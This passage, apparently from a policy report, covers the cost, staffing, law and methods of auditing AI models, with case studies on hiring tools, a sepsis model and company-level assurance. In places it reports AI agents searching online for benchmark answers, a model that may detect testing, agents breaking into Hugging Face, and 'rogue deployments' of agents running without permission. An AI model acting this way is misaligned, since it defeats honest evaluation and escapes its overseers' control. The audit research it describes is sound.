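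Cryptographers have another method, *multi-party computation*, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. It is expensive when the parties might cheat. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer image network this way could take up to 5 petabytes of communication and $450,000 in network fees.

### A valid proof of a bad test

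The main objection to these tools is that they prove that a computation took place, not that the test was a good one. If the bank chose which applications to run, for example, it could give a valid proof of the approval rates and the audit would still be worthless. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to check the input data separately, and that their method doesn't stop an attacker from tampering with the training data before the company commits to it.

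If a model grades a chatbot's answers, the proof has to cover that model too, and the grader's mistakes will carry over into the proven result. The proof would be just as valid if the test had too few prompts or the chatbot had detected that it was being tested.

The objection is less serious for a claim as precise as the bank's. An independent auditor could draw the applications at random and have the bank prove the approval rates without handing over the model. A frontier developer could prove just as rigorously that its model refused 3,000 requests for help with weapons, but specialists would still have to decide whether those were the right requests to test.

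## What audits cost in money, time and skilled people

Published costs for testing AI models can differ by a factor of 80,000. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI models*, describe ModelAuditor, a tool that checks a medical imaging model for about 50 cents, though that figure leaves out most of the cost of a narrow audit. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 testing general-purpose models as agents, but this was not a safety audit.

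### A 50-cent check

ModelAuditor, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can audit an imaging model in 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop. A user gives it the trained model and a set of labeled images, and tells it where the model will be used. Two sub-agents then debate which measures of accuracy matter and which of 22 kinds of image change to simulate, such as different tissue stains or heavier file compression. The software applies the chosen changes to 10% of the images and records how much worse the model does. The agent then writes a report in plain language.

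A cheap check can find a serious fault in a model. Kuhn and Buettner used an agent to test a leading melanoma classifier, and told the agent that rural clinics would be using smartphone photos. Modest changes in brightness cut the share of melanomas that the classifier caught from 59% to 47%. The classifier also did worse on real photos from other hospitals, many of which were unevenly lit.

Labeling is the expensive part. Kuhn and Buettner used public datasets with existing labels, the largest of which has 224,316 chest X-rays. The auditor of a new product would need images from the hospitals that plan to use it, and the developer must not have trained on them. If two radiologists each spent one minute on each of 5,000 X-rays, the work would take 167 hours in total and cost about $33,000 at $200 an hour. Someone would also have to get permission to use the patients' images, and a specialist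 would have to decide whether the simulated changes resemble those hospitals' equipment. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that simulations can't cover everything, so hospitals would still have to pay for monitoring.

A developer that runs ModelAuditor on images it chose itself has done an evaluation, not an audit. An outside auditor would need a separate set of labeled images. After paying for the labels once, the auditor could test each later version of the model for another 50 cents, as long as the images stayed secret and still represented the hospitals' patients.

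### A $40,000 leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares AI agents on coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Its 21,730 agent runs on nine models and nine benchmarks cost $40,000, or about $1.84 per run and $4,400 per model.

This figure does not include staff time. Before Kapoor and colleagues wrote shared software for the task, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. Running the tests one after another would have taken weeks, so they also built a system that spread them across hundreds of virtual machines and finished in hours.

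Somebody then has to check what the agents did. The researchers examined the logs of four benchmarks with help from language models and found that some agents had searched online for a benchmark's answers instead of doing the task. They also found that one scaffold had leaked data that invalidated its results, but only after they had spent a significant amount running it.

HAL also didn't test for hacking or help with weapons, which are central to a frontier safety audit. According to Hugging Face's survey of evaluation costs, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the $40,000 covers only one run of each test.

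### A cost formula

The cost of testing a language model is roughly

cost = (tasks × repeats × tokens per run × price per token) + grading + staff

In HAL, multiplying tasks by repeats gives 21,730 runs. The logs hold about 2.5 billion tokens, or 115,000 per run, so the average price is $16 per million tokens. That seems high, because even Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive of the nine models, cost $15 per million input tokens. Its output cost $75 per million, so long answers may explain the average, or the published count may leave out some of the tokens the researchers paid for.

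ModelAuditor's token cost comes from the agent that does the checking. The imaging model being checked runs on a laptop for almost nothing. A typical check uses 75,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, that costs about 38 cents, a little below the 50 cents that Kuhn and Buettner report.

The table adds assumed staff costs to both cases, based on an engineer's salary of $182,000 a year. The assumption is that the narrow audit needs one engineer for a month and the leaderboard needs five. HAL's benchmarks come with their own grading, so the table has no separate line for grading.

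| | One imaging model | HAL, nine models, one run of each test | HAL, nine models, eight runs of each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | $0.38 | $40,000 | $320,000 |
| Expert labels (assumed) | $33,000 | – | – |
| Engineers (assumed) | $15,000 | $76,000 | $76,000 |
| Total | $48,000 | $116,000 | $396,000 |
| Total per model | $48,000 | $13,000 | $44,000 |

Under these assumptions, the narrow audit costs about as much per model as the eight-run leaderboard, because expert labels replace computing as the main expense. But the narrow auditor could test the next version for almost nothing, while HAL's operators would have to pay for all their runs again. The narrow audit would also give a direct answer about the model's one task, while HAL's scores would still be weak evidence about most of what people do with a general-purpose model.

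### Why repeats matter

Agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would have passed all eight runs on only 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸). The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a single run can't show. A single run also can't show an auditor whether an agent always refuses a dangerous task.

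Running everything in HAL eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The repeats would measure reliability on the existing tasks, but they wouldn't make those tasks more representative.

Longer runs cost even more. Some of AISI's hacking tests need 10 million tokens per attempt, almost 90 times HAL's average. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, running 100 such tasks eight times each would use 8 billion tokens and cost $40,000 for a single model. With a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, the cost could reach $200,000.

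Grading an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and grades the work against 8,316 criteria. By Hugging Face's figures, the runs cost about $8,000 with OpenAI's o1 model. Grading them with a smaller model, o3-mini, costs $1,320, but grading with o1 would cost about $16,600. OpenAI also made a version that doesn't execute the agent's code, which halves the cost of the runs and cuts grading to $10 per paper, but no longer tests whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

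Spending more doesn't reliably improve a model's performance. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and solved 42%. An auditor trying to find the most a model can do doesn't know in advance which scaffold will work best, and may have to pay to test several.

These sums are small for a developer that has spent $50 million to $100 million on training. But Hugging Face reports that academics, government institutes and journalists who test frontier agents now tend to run out of money before they reach the limits of their methods. An auditor with deeper access sometimes needs fewer queries, though this doesn't shorten long agent runs.

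### Cutting the number of tests

Researchers can drop most of the questions from a fixed test and still rank models in nearly the same order. Running HELM, a large set of language-model tests from 2022, on 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in total. Researchers later cut the computing it needed by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept almost the same ranking. Another group reduced MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

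This works because many questions don't help to tell models apart. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, has no effect on the ranking. The MMLU group used *item response theory*, a method from school testing that uses past results to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They could then keep a small set of informative questions and use them to estimate the score on the rest.

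Agent tests can be shortened much less. The best method that Hugging Face found keeps only the tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 with little change to the ranking. Agent benchmarks are often small already, and two of HAL's have only 45 and 50 tasks. Each remaining task still requires a long run with many steps, and the result may differ from one run to the next. Even a 3.5-fold cut would leave the eight-run version of HAL costing about $91,000, more than twice as much as the original.

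Preserving the ranking of models is also not enough to support a safety claim, because model A can do better than model B when both are unsafe. Suppose a model passes all 14,000 questions in a safety test. By the rule of three, its failure rate on similar questions is probably below about 0.02%. If it had passed only 100 of those questions, picked at random, the auditor could conclude only that the rate is probably below 3%. Choosing the 100 questions that best separate past models would help with the ranking, but the 3% bound would no longer hold because the sample wouldn't be random.

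The 30%-to-70% filter keeps only tasks of middling difficulty, which could hide the results that matter most. It removes tasks that earlier models almost never solved, where a dangerous capability will probably first appear as a rare success. It also removes tasks that earlier models almost always handled well, where a safety failure may appear as a rare lapse. The filter could still save money on routine comparisons between versions, leaving more for the hardest tasks.

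### How long an audit takes

Money can speed up the computing in an audit, as HAL showed by cutting evaluation time from weeks to hours. It does less to speed up work that needs people, such as the repairs that stretch METR's time-horizon tests over a week or more. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) allow a month for weapons specialists to probe one model for dangerous capabilities.

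Outside evaluators may get only about a week before a release, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run a set of benchmarks on software that already works, but not for a month of expert probing or a study in which volunteers do laboratory work.

The model may also change during the audit or soon after it. Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, among others, in October 2026, and both companies had newer versions by the time of Epoch's November tests. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the weights behind a model's name without notice, and that services reselling access to several models can serve a compressed version under the same name. An auditor who needs eight runs of every test could therefore average results from two different models.

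A proposal in Massachusetts would require yearly compliance audits, as Illinois will, and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). The evaluators would get access to models before release and could question the companies.

Four months is long enough to prepare tests, complete the month of expert probing and write up the findings. But new versions arrive so quickly that an evaluation every four months could miss one entirely. The auditor could rerun a small set of automated tests on each new version and save the expensive work for the scheduled evaluation or a big jump in capability. Someone would have to decide in advance how big a jump should trigger a full evaluation.

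The Massachusetts proposal to require independent AI evaluations may not become law. The state Senate passed it in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version has no such provision (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators have been working on a joint text since 30 July, and the bill will expire unless both chambers pass one by 5 January. OpenAI has warned that the plan would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

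### Too few auditors

Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to carry out the Massachusetts plan, and that training more may take longer than many realize. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of those skills at the University of Texas School of Law, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but thinks the difficulty can be overcome. Bramwell (2026) complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that even the lighter Illinois law relies on a profession that doesn't exist yet.

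Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role. Chiodo told Krywko that a role missing from the audit team can't be audited. Chiodo also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, since a team with a million documents and nobody to explain them can't get anything done. Providing that access also takes up the developer's staff time, which none of the published costs include.

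Chiodo's rule makes sense for an audit of everything a company does, but auditing a single claim takes fewer people. The bank's auditor needs a statistician and somebody who understands lending. An auditor checking whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons needs biologists and people skilled at elicitation, but probably not an expert on the chips used in training. Under Chiodo's rule, a frontier audit needs more kinds of specialist as the claims become broader, and a small profession will find it hard to supply them.

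Stein and colleagues estimated how many people governments might need to audit AI. They compared nine systems for auditing risky industries, mostly in the US, and scaled the number of public employees to the revenue of the US advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Aviation has about 1,800 public employees doing this work, or 29 for every $1 billion of revenue. The same ratio would give about 720 for AI.

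| Industry | Public audit staff in the US | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Accounting | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

The range is wide because governments divide the work differently. Private firms audit company accounts, so the government needs only a few people to oversee them. Aviation regulators do much more of the checking themselves. Stein and colleagues think frontier AI currently resembles aviation and nuclear power, because the risks are serious and uncertain and the evidence is sensitive. They conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of auditors. They would have public employees run the most sensitive model tests, especially those with grey-box or white-box access, and leave benchmarks and reviews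 of company procedures to supervised private firms.

They describe the numbers as rough first estimates and acknowledge that revenue may not track the need for audits. The method is fragile. Applied to cybersecurity staffing at nuclear plants, it turns 40 people in a small industry into as many as 2,000 for AI. The AI industry has grown since 2024, so the same ratios would give higher numbers today.

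If regulators consider the risks critical, Stein and colleagues estimate that expert red-teaming of one model would take 10 to 100 person-months, and tests for dangerous behaviors such as deception or self-copying would take another 10 to 100. Three rounds a year would take 60 to 600 person-months, or 5 to 50 full-time staff for each developer and 25 to 250 for five developers. These estimates date from early 2024, before auditors could hand much of the work to an AI model, as METR did at OpenAI.

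High salaries make recruitment harder. Stein and colleagues found that deep-learning engineers earn $150,000 to $182,000 on average, compared with $85,000 to $95,000 for financial accountants. At $182,000 each, a public body with 200 such engineers would spend about $36 million a year on salaries before buying any computing.

### Sharing results and paying for audits

Hugging Face argues that testing costs so much partly because different groups pay for the same tests. A developer runs a benchmark, then an academic group and an audit firm run it again on the same model, often because the developer published only a final score. If the developer also published each answer, with the prompt and scaffold that produced it, the others could spend their money on new tests. The EvalEval Coalition, a group working on evaluation methods, has created a common format for such records, called Every Eval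 Ever, and a public collection of results.

The article claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. That seems too optimistic, because using a result twice at best halves the cost, and filtering agent tasks by difficulty already saves at least as much. But reuse can be combined with filtering, and sharing records doesn't require anyone to drop the hardest tasks.

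An auditor has to check a developer's shared results, but rerunning a random sample would be cheaper than repeating every test. Auditors can't publish everything they find, because some test questions have to stay secret and a record of a successful attack might help someone repeat it. Sharing therefore suits general benchmarks better than tests of weapons or hacking capabilities, which are among the most expensive to run.

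Auditors need somebody to pay for their work. The free computing credits that METR used at OpenAI were worth about ten times the cost of HAL. When the company under audit provides the credits or the contract, the auditor has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's two new laws on AI auditors, has heard evaluators say "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026).

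The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they don't depend on companies choosing them. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for audits with a mix of public money and industry fees. Either arrangement could provide a computing budget that the developer doesn't control, but neither can immediately produce experienced auditors. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill that allows for this shortage. Jacobs told Irwin that the government would do some evaluations itself while independent organizations build up their staff.

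## How legally required audits of narrow systems have worked

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023 as the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Researchers have found few published audits, and many of those use incomplete or unsuitable data. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) distinguishes between technical feasibility (whether the methods a rule needs exist) and institutional feasibility (including whether anyone can enforce it). Narrow models are generally easier to test than frontier models, but New York's problems with auditing them have been mostly institutional.

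### The impact ratio

The law covers jobs based in New York City, including remote jobs associated with an office there. An employer or employment agency that uses an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion must get the yearly bias audit, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. These duties fall on the employer, although most employers lease their tools from a vendor.

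The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 30% of one group and the highest rate is 40%, that group's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply. Publication was meant to help job seekers make informed choices and push employers toward fairer tools.

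Some tools give each candidate a score instead of a decision. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a disparity among the top candidates. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 51% of the men and 49% of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, and that group includes 12% of the men and 8% of the women, the ratio for interviews is 0.67.

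### Why few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ for other kinds of work.

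The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When the researchers contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

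For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts, some of whom blamed the narrow definition on lobbying by vendors and large employers. Civil society groups had warned before the law took effect that employers would use the wording to declare themselves exempt. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* still described the law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior meaningfully.

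Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. A low impact ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case. Fines for breaking Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 a day, for a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues note that a federal case or private lawsuit can cost much more. The reports the students found contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have produced few large disparities, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

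### What the auditors measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits, in 44 reports, that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study's nine ratios out of 386, because one report contains many ratios. The 13 distinct reports in that study averaged about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about half of all reports that size would have at least one.

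An auditor can calculate an impact ratio in a spreadsheet, but getting suitable data is much harder. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real candidates, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell what the rest used. Some of the test data seemed unrelated to how the tool works. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random-number generator had produced the candidates' scores. If the generator's output doesn't depend on group membership, the ratios will tend toward 1 however unfair the real tool is.

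Auditors may also combine records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little of its own data, even if its cutoff score differs from the other employers'. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

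Missing personal details are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some candidates' race or sex was unknown, and several audits had more candidates with missing details than with complete ones. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 women and 40% of the men, so the ratio is 1. Another 500 candidates didn't give their sex. If all 500 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 400/1,500, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 500 were women whom it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.5.

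Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many candidates had missing details. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but this relies on the extreme assumption that all the candidates with missing details belonged to one group. When the researchers assumed that these candidates had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The law also lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could be 199 people out of 10,000. The omitted groups were often Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

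Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted handing over data because they wanted to protect trade secrets and sensitive information. Some auditors guessed candidates' race or sex from their names, although the rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so limited that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

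These measurement failures have little to do with how complicated the tools are. An auditor who had complete records of one employer's candidates and the employer's real cutoff score could avoid most of them without looking inside the model.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had surveyed 32 companies and found one breach. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, N'dure reports. They also placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.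 This is a serious problem because enforcement has relied on complaints, and candidates rarely know whether the law covers the tool that scored them.

*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) counts 13 recommendations in the review. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to adopting most of them. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so would benefit from stricter enforcement.

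More inspections would probably lead more employers to publish their audit results, but they wouldn't fix the law's narrow scope. A company that gives the tool slightly less weight than an interview would still be exempt. A bad result would also still have no consequences under this law.

### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine provides better evidence that outsiders can measure a narrow model well. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better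 than guessing. At a typical alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays.

No law required this test. The researchers could do it because the hospital had the model's scores for its own patients and records that showed who had developed sepsis. New York's auditors often lacked comparable data. The researchers didn't need to see how the model worked inside.

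In outside tests, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic's results may have differed from these partly because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could get credit for predicting cases the doctor had found.

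Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. This time, the outside results were broadly in line with Epic's own AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

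To compare the hospitals, the researchers set the alert level at each one so that the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Alert level (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Median warning before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
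| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

If Michigan used Emory's alert level of 37, it would miss many of the cases that a level of 14 catches. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients.

The results also depend on what counts as a correct prediction. The table counts any alert before sepsis began as correct, and some patients had hundreds of scores. When the researchers tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

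The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases.

A published finding doesn't oblige a hospital to act on it. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original.

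### How US regulators review medical AI

A company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical AI device in the US. Most AI devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of low- or moderate-risk device can take a route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. The FDA mostly reviews tests that the company ran or paid for, rather than testing the model independently.

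A company normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI developers, who may want to retrain a model every few months. In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The plan describes the expected changes and how the company will make and test them, and it assesses their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new review. For example, a plan for a tumor detector might allow retraining on images from a new scanner if the detector still finds at least 90% of the tumors in a fixed test set.

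Such a plan suits a narrow model because the company and the FDA can agree in advance which results to measure, which would be much harder for a chatbot.

The FDA's rules also don't cover all medical software. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports a clinician's decision, provided the clinician can review the reasons for its recommendation. Hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without FDA clearance. In 2022, FDA guidance listed software that raises sepsis alerts as an example of a medical device.

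### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU requires a *conformity assessment* before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. The company must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, including those for risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. In some cases, an outside organization designated by an EU country, called a *notified body*, carries out the assessment.

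| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product |

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes notified bodies as checking documents and risk management and carrying out tests. It also suggests that these bodies will evaluate hiring and education systems, but the EU AI Act leaves those assessments to the provider. A European bank would likewise assess its own loan-scoring model internally, without an outside audit.

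The EU's system has no track record yet because the requirements don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. Most of the official standards were still unfinished in October 2026. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the provider has to decide for itself what counts as accurate enough, and a regulator may later disagree. If the standards for biometric systems aren't ready in time, providers will need a notified body to assess those systems unless the European Commission issues substitute specifications.

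A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. As in the US, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, at least for systems that keep learning after release.

### Problems outside the model

An auditor can measure a narrow model accurately and still miss a problem in what it predicts or how people use its predictions. Centennial College in Ontario has a model that predicts which new students are unlikely to finish their program, so that the college can offer them support. In *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model from the college's records and design documents and tested the copy on 15,461 students. Their audit was a research project and was not legally required.

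The copy was right for 82% of domestic students and 91% of international students. A model that predicted success for everyone would already have been right for 67% of domestic and 85% of international students, the shares who succeeded in the college's records. Among domestic students who didn't succeed, the copy wrongly predicted success for 32% of the women and 23% of the men, and for 61% of those aged 36 to 40.

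The choice of target causes a problem that more accurate predictions wouldn't fix. The college counts a student as unsuccessful after a withdrawal, a failure or a transfer to another institution, but its advisers treat the prediction as a sign that the student needs help. Even a perfect model would flag a student who is happily transferring to a university, and would not flag one who struggles for years but eventually graduates.

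The college then labels the 23% of students with the lowest predicted chances of success High Risk, the next 27% Medium Risk and the rest Low Risk. Because these shares are fixed, 23% of students would still be labeled High Risk even if everyone's chances improved. Students in the Medium tier have anywhere from about a 40% to an 80% chance of success, and the model's probabilities are much less reliable there than in the Low tier. Advisers may therefore read the model's uncertainty as a moderate need for help.

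Among students who didn't succeed, 74% of the men and 63% of the women had been in the High Risk tier. McConvey and colleagues conclude that the tiers amplify differences between groups, but part of their evidence is weak because it compares two different quantities. Unsuccessful international students were 1.12 times as likely as unsuccessful domestic students to be in the High Risk tier, and the researchers compare this with a 1.08-fold difference in the model's accuracy. They also had no data on who received support, so they couldn't check whether the tiers helped or harmed anyone.

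The researchers suggest replacing the fixed shares with probability thresholds, which the college could do without retraining the model. Choosing a better target would be harder, because students and advisers may think of success as useful skills, a suitable career or wellbeing, and the college's records don't measure any of these.

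## Auditing the developer or a single use of the model

Model tests can't show that a frontier model is safe for everything people might do with it. Auditors can narrow the question by examining the company that builds the model, including how it trains, stores, tests and uses all its models. They can also examine only one use of the model, such as sorting insurance claims.

### Why audit the company

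The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on an internal research prototype. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an auditor who tested only the models OpenAI was about to release would have missed that prototype. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, for example on whether its monitoring covers every model in use and how staff respond to worrying behavior.

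Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for the mistake of treating a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. An auditor might test a well-behaved public chatbot while staff use a riskier model internally. A company might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack might still help with each step if the user spreads the steps over separate chats. A company might protect its public service well but its weights poorly, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

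METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an early company-level assessment, examines whether AI agents inside the participating companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). Capability tests mostly address means, so METR also had to know how the companies supervise their agents to judge opportunity.

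### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can give. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Ready by (January 2026 estimate) |
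|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs and output probabilities from several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; computing records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
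| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

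At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says about anything outside the tests. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, compares written policies with what staff describe, and checks that the tested model is the one customers use.

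Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the highest level of auditing in practice at the time. They recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI went beyond AAL-1 in its interviews and detailed records, but it was too short and narrow for AAL-2.

For AAL-3, auditors would need reliable *compute accounting*, which means tracking what a company does with all its chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Together they perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day, or about 10²⁷ in four months. If the auditor can't account for 10% of that, the developer could have used it for an undisclosed training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Illinois law applies.

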